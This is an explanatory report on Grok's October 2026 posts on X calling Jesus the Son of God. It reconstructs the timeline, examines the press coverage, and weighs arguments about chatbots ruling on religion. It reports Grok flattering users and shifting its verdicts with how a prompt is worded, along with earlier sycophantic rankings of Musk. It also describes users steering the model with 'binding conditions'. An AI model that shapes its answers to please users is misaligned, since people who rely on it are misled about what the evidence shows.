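# Grok's statements of October 2026 that Jesus is the Son of God

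## What Grok is and how it answers on X

Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Elon Musk's company xAI makes it and runs it inside the social network X, which Musk also controls. On 1 October 2026, a user of X asked Grok to remove the fake gods from a picture of many deities and religious figures, and Grok posted a picture showing only Jesus. Over the next day, it told other users that Jesus is the Son of God. The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) described both celebration and outrage on X. How significant those replies are depends partly on how Grok generates them.

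### The company and the model

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company announced the first Grok that November. xAI merged with X in 2025, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired the merged company, according to the list of announcements headed by SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). The AI unit then went by the name SpaceXAI. On 4 October, three days after the picture appeared, Musk agreed to rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are all names for the same organisation, and xAI is still the familiar one.

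Grok is also the name of a series of language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce likely and useful continuations of whatever text it receives. The model writes the chatbot's sentences, and xAI replaces the model every few months while the chatbot keeps its name. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) explained that the first phase of training produces a "base model", which the company then improves by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on set tasks. Grok can therefore write sentences about religion that no xAI employee wrote. The training text, the rewards, the company's standing instructions and the user's wording can all influence those sentences, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes.

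xAI's announcements do not settle which model wrote the October replies. In xAI's *Bringing Grok 4.5 to iOS, Android, Web, and X* (2026), dated 22 July, the company wrote that Grok 4.5 "now powers Grok wherever you use it" and named X among the places. Two newer models followed, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, ten days before the exchange. The company promoted Grok 4.7 mainly for coding and office work, and its list of announcements up to the middle of October has no entry about moving X to either of the newer models. Grok 4.5 is a reasonable guess, but xAI could have made the switch without announcing it.

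Pictures come from a different line of models, which xAI calls Imagine. The company released Imagine Image 2.0, which makes and edits pictures, on 7 August 2026, so it is the most likely source of the picture of Jesus, though no announcement confirms this.

### How people use the @grok account

People can talk to Grok privately on its website and in its apps. On X, anyone can type "@grok" in a post, and the @grok account replies publicly below it. xAI opened this feature to all users in August 2025, with tighter limits for those who do not pay.

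Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild* (2026), counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. They also collected 41,735 exchanges between 15 August and 17 November 2025 and used another language model to sort them by purpose, after checking its judgement against their own on a small sample. Users asked for information in about half of the exchanges (51%), for a fact check in 21.7%, and for support in an argument in 18.9%. In 13.5% the user was arguing with Grok itself, and 12.4% were creative. An exchange could have more than one purpose. Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that called on it.

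*Asking Grok* (2026), a separate study of the account, found that users made 79.8% of their requests as replies within existing threads. Mei and colleagues found that requests deeper in a thread involved more fact-checking and quarrelling. They describe users who treated Grok as a "truth arbiter", asking it to settle a dispute in front of an audience, and others who wanted it to argue for a view they already held. Some users were curious about Grok itself and asked whether it was conscious or believed in God, a year before the October conversation.

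Few people see a typical Grok reply. The median reply had 20 views after 48 hours in Mei and colleagues' data, and 44 in the data of *Asking Grok*. But the post that began the October dispute drew millions of views before it disappeared from X. Grok may have answered similar requests before, in the same way or differently, without anyone noticing.

### From a tagged post to a reply

When a user tags Grok, software first gives the model the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from xAI that precedes every user's message. It then adds the post that tagged Grok, any attached picture, and some of the thread. The model may also search the web and X. xAI built both kinds of search into Grok 4 in July 2025, and its instructions for that model mention tools for reading users' profiles, posts and links. It is difficult to tell from a reply how much of the thread the model was given.

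The model then writes, and it does so a fragment at a time. It has no file of finished answers to consult. It treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token that could come next it calculates a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. The software picks one token at random, weighted by probability, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new scores, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

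A hypothetical example shows why the wording varies. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. Its chance rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. At any of these settings, someone who sends the same request several times will probably see both tokens, though a screenshot on X records only one run. Each token affects all those after it, so two replies that differ at the third word can end differently. If a model strongly favours one answer, its replies will usually agree in substance and differ in phrasing, but if it is nearly balanced between answers, chance or a user's choice of adjective can change the substance too.

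When a user asks for a picture, the language model usually writes an instruction and sends it, with the original picture, to an image model, a program that has learned to produce pictures from descriptions. The image model returns a new picture, and the account attaches it to the reply. This kind of editing is closer to repainting a picture than to cutting parts out of it, so a figure kept in the edit may come back in a different pose or style. Picture replies used to be rare. In the autumn of 2025, Mei and colleagues found images or video in only 0.1% of Grok's posts.

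xAI's announcements leave open how the @grok account divides this work between its models, and for the picture of 1 October the division matters. The language model may have decided for itself which figures were fake gods and sent an instruction to keep only Jesus. It may equally have passed on the user's phrase as it stood, in which case the image model matched the words "fake gods" to the figures in front of it by whatever associations it had picked up in training. The first would be something like a judgement, in words, about which religion is true. The second would be closer to a habit of association between words and pictures. The finished picture looks the same either way.

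At least one user asked Grok why it had left Jesus in the picture, but no one can find out the reason simply by asking. The question starts a new run, in which the model receives the thread as it now stands, including the picture and the question, and writes a likely and useful answer. It cannot look back at the calculations that produced the picture, which may have taken place in another program. If the software kept the instruction to the image model and showed it to the language model again, the answer could draw on that, but a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

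If the same language model, under the same standing instructions, handled both the request for the picture and the request to explain it, the explanation is still evidence of how that model tends to write about Jesus and other religious figures when a user raises the subject. It is weak evidence of what caused the picture.

### The published system prompts

xAI can change the system prompt more quickly than anything else that shapes Grok's replies. Training a model takes weeks or months, while a new sentence in the prompt can affect the next answer. Most AI companies keep these instructions private, but xAI published some of its own in May 2025. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of an article from The Verge, describes their contents. In the prompt for the @grok account, xAI told the model that it was "extremely skeptical", did not defer blindly to mainstream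 authority or media, and held to truth-seeking and neutrality.

A different prompt governs the private chat assistant. An unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), records its wording in July 2025. On controversial questions that called for a search, xAI told the model to look for sources representing all sides and to assume that opinions in the media were biased. It also told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reprints a Grok 4 prompt that also includes the advice to "trust your own knowledge and values". xAI revised its instructions again that July to demand "independent analysis", as The Decoder reported in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

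None of these lines mentions religion, and a model that follows them could answer the question of whether Jesus is divine in more than one way. Neutrality and the advice to represent all sides would favour describing what each tradition holds. The suspicion of established opinion and the permission to say unpopular things would fit better with a plain yes or no. The prompts were evidently written for questions about news and politics, which a search can often settle, and they give little guidance on a question that believers and unbelievers have argued over for two thousand years.

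SpaceXAI publishes prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok account in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. As of September 2026, the company had last updated the folder on 18 November 2025, the day after it released Grok 4.1. It had since released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 without changing the folder, although it was updating other folders on GitHub as late as September. The company may have left its prompts unchanged through all of those releases, but it seems more likely that it stopped publishing the changes.

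Even when xAI was updating the folder, it did not always match the prompt Grok was using. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI had blamed for a run of antisemitic replies was missing from the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI updating the folder by hand and urged the company to automate the process. The system prompt in use on 1 October 2026 is unknown, and it may or may not have contained an instruction about religion.

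### What "Son of God" means

In mainstream Christian teaching, the title "Son of God" means that Jesus is himself divine. It does not mean that God fathered a child as humans do, or only that Jesus was unusually holy. Christians hold that there is one God in three persons, the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and that the Son became human in Jesus. The Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that many churches still recite, calls him "true God from true God". Christians believe that God raised Jesus from the dead after his execution, and most see this resurrection as the main confirmation that he is divine. A few groups, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, use the title but deny that Jesus is equal to God.

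Judaism teaches that God is one and indivisible and does not take human form. The Hebrew Bible calls the people of Israel and their king God's son, but it treats neither as divine. Muslims honour Jesus as a prophet and as the Messiah, born of the virgin Mary. But the Qur'an says that God neither begets nor is begotten, and most Muslims understand it to deny that Jesus died on the cross, so they do not share the Christian belief that he rose from the dead. Many Hindus are willing to revere Jesus as a teacher, or as one of many appearances of the divine, but reject the Christian claim that he is the only one. Buddhists generally do not believe in a creator God who could have a son, and atheists do not believe in any god. Anyone who calls Jesus the Son of God in the mainstream Christian sense therefore contradicts a central teaching of both Judaism and Islam.

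## What was asked and what Grok replied

According to The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026), the picture behind the exchange showed Thor from Marvel's films, Kratos from the *God of War* video games, Egyptian and Aztec gods, the founders of other world religions, Satan, and Jesus. Several of these figures are not gods in the traditions they come from. Most Christian teaching describes Satan as a fallen angel, and followers of many religions regard their founders as human teachers or prophets.

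An X user asked Grok to remove the fake gods. The user's post has since disappeared, so its wording is known only second-hand. The Christian Post wrote "false gods" in its first report, but Grok wrote "fake gods" when it explained the picture two hours later, and that is probably the phrase the user typed. As far as the reports show, the user did not say which figures to remove, which left the choice to Grok.

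People had sent Grok requests of this kind before. *Groks Terrorist Test* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a picture of two women, each holding a child and a gun, one in a T-shirt and jeans and the other in a burqa. When someone told Grok to "remove the terrorist", it erased the woman in the burqa.

On 1 October Grok answered with a picture of Jesus alone, his hand raised. The text of the reply was "Done", according to The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026). Grok gave no reason for keeping Jesus until a user asked for one.

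### When Grok posted each reply

The Christian Post linked to most of Grok's posts, and each link contains the post's number. These numbers give much more exact times than the news reports do. When someone posts on X, the software counts the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. It then adds 22 binary digits, which identify the machine and keep apart posts from the same millisecond. Anyone can recover the time $t$ from a post number $n$ by removing those digits and adding the milliseconds between the start of 1970, where computers conventionally begin counting, and the moment in 2010:

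$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2^{22}} \right\rfloor + 1{,}288{,}834{,}974{,}657$$

The brackets mean the result of the division is rounded down. The post with the picture has the number 2105534781899337899. Dividing by $2^{22}$ (4,194,304) gives 501,998,610,949, and the addition brings this to 1,790,833,585,606 milliseconds. In Universal Time (UTC), 1 October 2026 began at 1,790,812,800,000, which is 20,785,606 milliseconds earlier, or 5 hours, 46 minutes and 26 seconds. Grok therefore posted the picture at about 05:46 UTC, or 1:46 a.m. in New York.

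The same calculation gives these times for the other replies:

| Time (UTC) | Grok's post |
|---|---|
| 1 October, 05:46 | The picture of Jesus alone, with "Done" |
| 1 October, 08:08 | Jesus "did not qualify" as a fake god |
| 1 October, 09:38 | Jesus is "not a fake god" |
| 1 October, 10:06 | The sources for his existence |
| 1 October, 17:58 | Jesus is "King of kings" |
| 1 October, 18:00 | He is king over the Buddha too |
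| 1 October, 23:02 | "Yes" to the Son of God and the resurrection |
| 2 October, 02:46 | "No" to Muhammad's Night Journey |

These posts span 21 hours. They all fell on 1 October in New York, which may be why American reports treat them as one day's events. Several users questioned Grok, in more than one conversation. Grok said that Jesus is the Son of God more than 17 hours after the picture, in reply to someone who asked specifically about that.

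The Christian Post reported that the early questions were asked in a thread under the picture but did not make clear whether the later ones were in the same thread. If they were, Grok's input for the later replies may have included some of its earlier ones, which would make the eight replies less independent of each other than they appear.

### From "did not qualify" to "King of kings"

At 08:08 a user asked why Grok had left Jesus in the picture. Grok answered that it had been told to take out the fake gods and that Jesus "did not qualify". Someone who thinks Jesus was only a human teacher could say the same, so this reply does not by itself assert that he is divine.

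Grok went further at 09:38, when it wrote that "Jesus is not a fake god". It called him a historical figure with "strong contemporary attestation", which would ordinarily mean that sources from his own lifetime mention him. It added that he had "claimed divinity through resurrection accounts" which launched the world's largest religion. The wording leaves it unclear whether Jesus or his followers made the claim. Grok also contrasted him with the "purely mythological figures" in the picture. That description fits Thor and Kratos, but Grok had also removed the founders of other religions, some of whom were certainly historical.

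Another user objected that there is no historical evidence that Jesus existed. Grok's answer, at 10:06, was the most detailed of the day. It began with a concession: "No primary sources from Jesus' lifetime name him", which it called typical for people outside the elite. This fits badly with the "strong contemporary attestation" of 28 minutes earlier. Grok then listed three writers:

- Paul, the early Christian missionary, wrote in about AD 50 that he had met Peter and James, "the Lord's brother".
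- Josephus, a Jewish historian, mentioned James as the brother of Jesus "who was called Christ" in about AD 93.
- Tacitus, a Roman historian, recorded in about AD 116 that Pontius Pilate executed Christ in the reign of Tiberius.

The user disputed that Jesus existed. Grok concluded that virtually all historians accept that he did, and this time it described the sources as "near-contemporary". The reply did not address whether Jesus was divine.

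The next reply in the table came nearly eight hours after this one. In between, at 13:26, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck praised Grok on X and assured his followers that the exchange was real. The replies that read most like professions of faith all came after his post. He may have drawn in users who wanted replies like these, but the picture was already spreading before he posted.

At 17:58 Grok wrote that "Jesus is King of kings and Lord of lords", and that his rule extends "over all creation". In the New Testament, the Book of Revelation gives this title to Christ returning in triumph. A hundred seconds later, Grok extended the claim to the Buddha. The Christian Post reported both replies without the users' questions, so its readers cannot tell whether the users asked for Grok's view, asked what the Bible teaches, or told Grok to make the statement. Grok would deserve a different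 kind of credit or blame in each case.

### The answers on the resurrection and the Night Journey

Most of the story's headlines came from Grok's reply at 23:02 to a user who asked whether Grok confessed "that Jesus is the Son of God" and believed that God had raised him from the dead. The question closely follows Paul's letter to the Romans (10:9), which promises salvation to anyone who confesses that Jesus is Lord and believes in their heart that God raised him. Many churches ask people a similar question at baptism.

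Grok began its answer with "Yes". It cited the Bible and what it called historical evidence for the empty tomb and for Jesus's appearances to his followers after his death. On that basis, it wrote, "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God", and it affirmed the resurrection in the same sentence. It did not cite a historian. Grok had named Paul, Josephus and Tacitus in its reply 13 hours earlier, but only to support the claim that Jesus existed.

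The user had asked what Grok confessed and believed, and Grok answered with the verb "affirm". Grok accepted the user's terms by opening with "Yes", but the rest of the sentence reads more like a conclusion drawn from evidence. A person can affirm that a statement is true without the trust and commitment that Christians usually mean by faith. Grok relied on this difference when it later denied being a Christian.

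At 02:46 on 2 October, Grok answered the political commentator Chad Felix Greene, who had asked whether it affirmed Muhammad as the prophet of Allah who travelled from Mecca to Jerusalem on a winged creature. Greene was referring to the Night Journey of Islamic tradition, in which Muhammad makes this trip in a single night, rises through the heavens, meets earlier prophets and receives instructions about daily prayer.

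Grok answered "No" to Greene's question, which combined two claims, that Muhammad was a prophet and that he made the journey. Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”* (2026) gave the reply in full. Grok accepted that Muhammad was a historical figure but wrote that the journey and the events in heaven "rest solely on Islamic texts without independent historical corroboration". The "No" appears to cover both claims, but the reason Grok gave applies only to the journey and the events in heaven.

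### The circuits and the denial of faith

Two more replies are harder to date. The Catholic Herald quoted Grok as telling a user, "If the people stay quiet, these circuits will still testify". The line adapts a saying of Jesus in the Gospel of Luke (19:40). As he rides into Jerusalem, some Pharisees tell him to silence his cheering disciples, and he answers that if they kept quiet, the stones would cry out. Grok must have written the line before 14:00 UTC on 2 October, when the Catholic Herald published its article.

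In the other reply, by contrast, Grok wrote that it has "no personal faith, soul, or capacity for religious commitment", as Christianity Daily reported. It added that affirming the historical evidence about Jesus "does not make me a Christian". IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) placed this denial after the religious claims, so Grok had made it by the afternoon of 6 October. It is unclear whether the denial came before or after the line about circuits.

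In the denial, Grok still treated the evidence as showing that Jesus is the Son of God and rose from the dead, and disowned only the faith that would normally go with that conclusion. But its wording changed slightly. At 23:02 it had affirmed that Jesus is the Son of God, while in the denial it spoke of affirming "the historical evidence" for this.

Grok had also expressed preferences for other religions. On 25 September, six days before the picture, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Says It Would Choose Taoism* (2026) reported that Grok had picked Taoism over Christianity when a user pressed it to choose. Grok described that answer as hypothetical. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that when a user had earlier asked which religion it would follow if it were human, Grok named Sanatan Dharma, a traditional name for Hinduism. These answers do not strictly contradict the ones about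 Jesus, since choosing a religion to follow differs from judging whether its claims are true. But they make it harder to read the October replies as expressing a settled Christian outlook.

### The views, the deletion and the silence from xAI

The Catholic Herald put the number of views of the original picture at 14 million. That figure does not show how many people saw Grok's edited version or read the answers that followed over the next day. Even so, the audience was far larger than usual for the @grok account, whose median reply in the autumn of 2025 had a few dozen views at most.

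The deleted post was apparently the user's request. The Christian Post described it as the one asking Grok to remove the false gods, and linked separately to Grok's reply with the picture. The Catholic Herald gave the view count on 2 October without mentioning a deletion, and The Christian Post reported the post gone on 6 October, so it probably disappeared between those dates. Either the user or X may have removed it, and neither has given a public reason. Without the request, anyone who finds Grok's "Done" has to rely on news reports and screenshots to learn what the user asked.

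Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have commented in the following week. Christianity Daily's report, for example, contains no statement from either. On 3 October Sam Altman, the chief executive of xAI's rival OpenAI, posted a warning against giving AI models religious authority, but he did not mention Grok.

### How accurately the press reported it

Most of the outlets that covered the exchange in its first week were Christian. The Catholic Herald reported it on 2 October, and the conservative American site Townhall followed on 4 October. The Christian Post published its main report on 6 October, and Christian Daily International republished the text within hours. Christianity Daily covered the story a day later. IBTimes UK, which reported it on 6 October, was the only general news site among these outlets. Reports from large newspapers and news agencies are hard to find, at least in English.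 Readers therefore learned of the story mainly from publications interested in its religious meaning, which quoted Grok accurately but sometimes described what it had done imprecisely.

The Catholic Herald wrote that Grok "refused to remove Christ", but no report shows that anyone had asked it to. The user had asked it to remove the fake gods, and Grok replied "Done", which is what a chatbot writes when it has carried out an instruction. If Grok had refused, it would have left the picture alone or said that it would not make the edit. The Herald described a choice about how to interpret the request as defiance.

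The same newspaper wrote that Grok had "declared its belief" in the divinity of Christ. This has some basis, since Grok answered "Yes" to a question that included the words "do you believe", but it leaves out Grok's statement that it has no faith. The headlines in The Christian Post and Christianity Daily also left the statement out, as did Townhall's headline, *AI Model ‘Affirms’ the Gospel and Doubles Down* (Rate, 2026). Christianity Daily reported the statement in the last paragraph of its article. IBTimes UK put it directly under the headline, where more people would see it.

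Some reports also combined separate replies. In its article of 7 October, The Christian Post wrote that when a user asked Grok to remove the fake gods, it produced the picture and stated that Jesus "did not qualify". The statement came more than two hours after the picture, following a second question. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) shortened the sequence further, stating in a summary that Grok called Jesus the Son of God "in response to a user request". That is true of the question at 23:02, but readers who know only about the picture could easily conclude that Grok had answered an image-editing request with a statement of doctrine. Where the press reported both question and reply, Grok spoke about Jesus or Muhammad only after a user had raised the subject.

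The Christian Post reported in its headline that Grok had affirmed the divinity of Christ while "citing historical record". This combines Grok's morning list of ancient writers with its evening affirmation, and makes Josephus and Tacitus look like witnesses to Jesus's divinity. The newspaper also wrote that Grok had denied Islam's key supernatural claims. Greene had asked about Muhammad's prophethood and one miraculous journey, but Grok's explanation covered only the journey and did not discuss the central Islamic claim that God revealed the Qur'an to Muhammad.

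## The case for welcoming Grok's answer

Robby Starbuck welcomed the picture of Jesus by posting "Based Grok is back (yes this is real)". "Based" is slang, common on the American right, for saying something unfashionable without apologising. The Christian Post printed the post beside its account of the celebration on X. "Back" implies that Grok had drifted, and Christians who followed the subject had some reason to think so. A year earlier, the *AI Christian Benchmark Executive Summary* (2025), presenting a test by The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, had listed Grok 4 among three chatbots that broadly guided readers away from the Christian faith.

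According to Rate's Townhall headline, Grok affirmed the Gospel and then doubled down, wording that reads as praise for holding a position under pressure. "The Gospel" normally includes the belief that Jesus died for human sins, which none of the reported replies mentioned. Townhall's description of the article highlighted "historical evidence of Jesus", so part of the appeal seems to have been that Grok gave reasons.

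Starbuck offered no argument, and it is hard to find a named pastor who commented on the October replies. But Christian writers had been publishing chatbots' answers about religion since at least the spring of 2025, and they supplied most of the arguments a defender of Grok would need.

### Truth-seeking, on religion as on anything else

In April 2023, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". That July he announced xAI, with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. The company repeated the promise in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on X, in a statement that said "xAI is training only truth-seeking", quoted in The Christian Post's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes Grok chatbot posts praising Hitler*.

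A Christian can take Musk at his word. If God exists and raised Jesus from the dead, those are important facts about the universe. Christianity is also open to this kind of scrutiny because it depends on a past event. Paul wrote that if Christ has not been raised, Christian faith is futile. Grok regularly gives opinions on whether past events happened, so its admirers can fairly ask why it shouldn't give one on the resurrection.

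This principle is hard to fault, and many of Grok's critics could accept it. They would say that the evidence points elsewhere or is inconclusive. Telling the truth also includes conveying how certain something is. Grok could have followed the evidence without beginning its answer with "Yes", by telling its questioner that nearly all historians accept that Jesus lived and that the Romans crucified him, but that they disagree about the resurrection.

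Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have said whether the aim extends to religious doctrine. Grok may also fail to meet the aim. Musk attributed the Hitler posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

### Whether declining to answer is neutral

When asked to choose between religions, many chatbots only describe what each one teaches. Some Christians think this apparent neutrality is itself a position. AI Central's *The Stones Cry Out*, a newsletter post apparently from the summer of 2025, states bluntly that a model that cannot say "Jesus is Lord" is "not neutral" and is "possessed" by something else. The newsletter credits these lines to "Chat", presumably ChatGPT.

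The same post contains better support for the argument. When someone asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to name the one true God and the one true religion, it declined. The newsletter reproduced the model's reasoning, in which it wrote that the question had "no objective 'correct' answer verified by empirical evidence" and that picking a religion could alienate users. A Christian who regards the resurrection as a well-supported event thinks the first claim is false, so a refusal on that ground takes a side.

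Veritas Quaesitor, a website that encourages people to question chatbots about miracles, traces the bias further back. It argues that models learn from writing in which miracles are practically impossible, so that even strong evidence leaves them unconvinced. Probability theory makes the point precise. A Bayes factor is the number of times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds that a person gave the claim beforehand:

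$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

Suppose the evidence for a miracle is 1,000 times more likely if the miracle happened than if it didn't. Someone who first gave the miracle one chance in a million should now give it about one in a thousand, while someone who started at one in a hundred should now be at about 91%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so a chatbot that calls the evidence insufficient is relying on a starting point that believers need not share. But most Christians also start with very low odds for the miracles of other religions.

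Bible Blog, an anonymous site, makes the stronger accusation that developers deliberately taught models to hedge whenever their reasoning approached Christian conclusions. The alleged method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later ones. Developers could do this, but training a model to be cautious about every religion would produce the same hedging on Christianity, so hedging alone does not show that anyone singled Christianity out.

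Chatbots also appear to leave religion out more often than people want. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) described research by a consortium of universities on moral and personal questions, including marriage and guilt. Americans expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of the answers, depending on the topic, but the models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. A person who regularly asks a chatbot for advice could conclude that religion has little to offer, even if no single answer said so.

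That finding supports mentioning religion more often, but not ruling on which religion is true. The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, addressed to the leaders of AI companies, asks for "reliable and thorough answers for every religious tradition". A chatbot could meet that request without choosing among the traditions. It could also decline to choose on the ground that people should not settle their faith by asking a chatbot. Declining for that reason does not treat all religious claims as equally unsupported, just as a judge who dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction has not found the two sides equally weak.

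### The verdict of a machine with no stake

The most ambitious argument treats Grok's answer as a reason to believe. Apologists, who argue publicly for Christianity, want the religion to be true, and some atheists don't. A chatbot has no such stake, since it has no soul to save or congregation to keep. The argument is that if it reads everything and sides with Christianity, its answer should count as some evidence.

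Christians had been making this argument about chatbots for more than a year. In June 2025 a columnist in The Washington Times found it "deeply fascinating" that ChatGPT judged Christianity compelling "after synthesizing all available information". Movieguide's *Here's What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity* reported approvingly on a user who demanded a one-word answer and got "Christianity". A blogger at Gehenna Revisited (2025) required Grok to accept a list of "binding conditions" before it answered, then published a result in favour of Jesus. Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, asked Grok to identify the one true God and the one true religion. According to AI Central, Grok replied that "the evidence points to Christianity as the one true religion".

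Torba's answer is the most useful of these because Grok described where it had looked. Grok cited GotQuestions.org and CompellingTruth.org, two websites that exist to defend Christianity, to support its claim that Christianity has the best historical support. It also wrote that "media biases are assumed", which closely matches xAI's July 2025 instruction to assume that media opinions were biased. So the supposedly disinterested verdict took its content from Christian apologists and followed a method that came at least partly from xAI.

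A language model has no access to first-century Jerusalem except through what people have written. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, a reader has one source, and an eleventh newspaper adds nothing. Grok's agreement with the Gospels is in the same position, because what it has learned about the empty tomb goes back to the Gospels and to people who had read them. Suppose $H$ is the claim that Jesus rose, $T$ is everything people have written that bears on it, and $V$ is Grok's verdict. If the verdict depends on the event only through the writing, then

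$$P(H \mid T, V) = P(H \mid T)$$

In words, someone who had read all the writing and weighed it correctly would learn nothing more about the resurrection from Grok.

Even Grok's line about circuits testifying if people stay quiet may have a human source. The line echoes Jesus's saying about the stones crying out, which AI Central had applied to Torba's exchange with Grok. The verse is famous, so Grok may have arrived at the line by itself, but Christians used the verse about Grok first.

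A defender can reasonably reply that nobody has read everything and weighed it correctly. Most people read a few books on the resurrection, usually from their own side, while a model has learned from believers, sceptics and scholars of other religions, in many languages. Jurors also depend entirely on what others tell them, yet a careful jury's verdict is worth having. Grok might similarly be a good judge of what people have written about the resurrection, even if it is a poor witness to the event.

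The point about independence does not refute this reply, which makes the value of the verdict depend on how well Grok judges. The Bayes factor expresses this as how many times more likely Grok was to say "Yes" if the evidence, fairly weighed, favours Christianity than if it does not. If the chances were 90% and 10%, the factor would be 9, and a reader who began undecided between the two possibilities should become 90% confident that the evidence favours Christianity. If they were 95% and 90%, because Grok nearly always says "Yes" to such a question, the reader should become only 51% confident.

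Nobody has measured these chances for the October replies, but earlier exchanges suggest that Grok's verdicts depend heavily on how people ask. Pastor Kyle, who publishes a blog called AI Discovers God, told Grok 3 to compare the major religions and "pursue one answer" to which is right, without pros and cons. Grok chose Christianity, writing that Roman and Jewish sources supported the Christian account and that no one at the time had refuted it. A comment under the post, apparently from a reader, describes a second attempt with a prompt that allowed for "a unifying theory" combining several faiths. This time Grok wrote that claims of the resurrection "lack independent corroboration beyond faith-based texts" and that the evidence "doesn't crown a winner", and it then supplied a unifying theory. The second prompt was no more neutral than the first, and each produced the kind of answer its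 wording allowed.

A writer on the website of Redeemer Salem, a church, recorded a conversation in which Grok first favoured atheism. When the writer asked whether the historical evidence for Jesus wasn't "somewhat compelling", Grok called it a fair point and allowed "some historical traction for Jesus". Gamereactor's *Musk's Grok AI ranks him fitter than LeBron, stronger than Tyson* reported that in late 2025 Grok ranked Musk above various athletes and geniuses, and above Jesus for speed of resurrection. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". If that explanation is right, the wording of a question might also produce a Christian answer.

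Different models also reach different verdicts. For The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, seven Christian scholars graded seven chatbots on seven questions that people often type into Google, such as whether God exists and whether Jesus rose from the dead. G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), a set of slides about the test, records that its designers had expected little variation, because the models share much of their technology and data. Two chatbots nudged readers towards Christianity, three nudged them away, and two gave all sides roughly equal treatment. DeepSeek, which had declined to answer in AI Central's example, scored highest. The designers inferred from the answers that the differences came from choices made in training and from which sources each model tends to cite. Whatever the cause, the spread is a problem for anyone who wants to treat one model's verdict as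 what the whole literature shows.

Grok has shown different leanings in different tests. In the 2025 benchmark, it steered readers away from Christianity. In the university consortium's 2026 research on religious conversion, it had the strongest biases of any model tested and favoured Catholics and Protestants, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. The two tests measured different things, so Grok may not have changed as much as the results suggest. The evidence about the first century hardly changed between the tests, so if Grok did move towards Christianity, xAI's changes to the model are the likelier cause.

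Christians have less reason to share a disappointing answer than a favourable one, so the published answers look more consistent than the full set would. Suppose a model chose Christianity in one run out of five. A user who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, and if thousands of users tried, favourable screenshots would almost certainly appear. A better test would put the question to several models in many wordings and publish every answer. Until someone does that, Grok's "Yes" should have very little influence on an undecided reader, and the arguments Grok cited deserve more attention than the fact that it cited them.

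### Christians who did not want the endorsement

Some Christians who believe everything Grok affirmed would still rather not hear it from a chatbot. Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom, gave one reason in *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, published by Christian Daily International two months before the Grok exchange. He had turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, though he shared some of the views it was supposed to express. Anyone can tell a chatbot to answer as a conservative, a Marxist or a medieval theologian, and Petri called a worldview that a system prompt can install "a costume". He wanted a machine to help him find out when he was wrong. On this view, Christians who enjoy Grok's answer should be a little suspicious of why they enjoy it.

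Others object that correct words are a small part of Christianity. A writer for The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, complained before October that chatbots reduce Christian identity to holy phrases and leave out grace, mercy, humility and patience. "The model believes nothing," the writer added. The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), a 2 December column about AI in general, argues that Christians don't need a theology from Silicon Valley because God has already given them his word. To someone who holds that view, it doesn't matter whether Grok agrees with the Bible.

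Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, rejected Grok's authority more angrily in 2025, after it told a user that whether she was a Christian was "subjective". "The judgement seat belongs to GOD, not you a non-human AI platform," she replied, as AlterNet's *'Fake news and propaganda'* reported. Greene was defending herself, but by the same principle, a Christian who dismisses Grok when it questions a believer's faith cannot consistently treat it as an authority when it affirms the creed.

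The New Testament has passages that could support either celebrating Grok's answer or objecting to it. Those who celebrated could cite Luke 19:40, where Jesus says the stones would cry out if his disciples fell silent. But in Luke 4:41, demons shout that Jesus is the Son of God, and he orders them to be quiet, although what they say is true.

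## The objections to a chatbot that rules on religion

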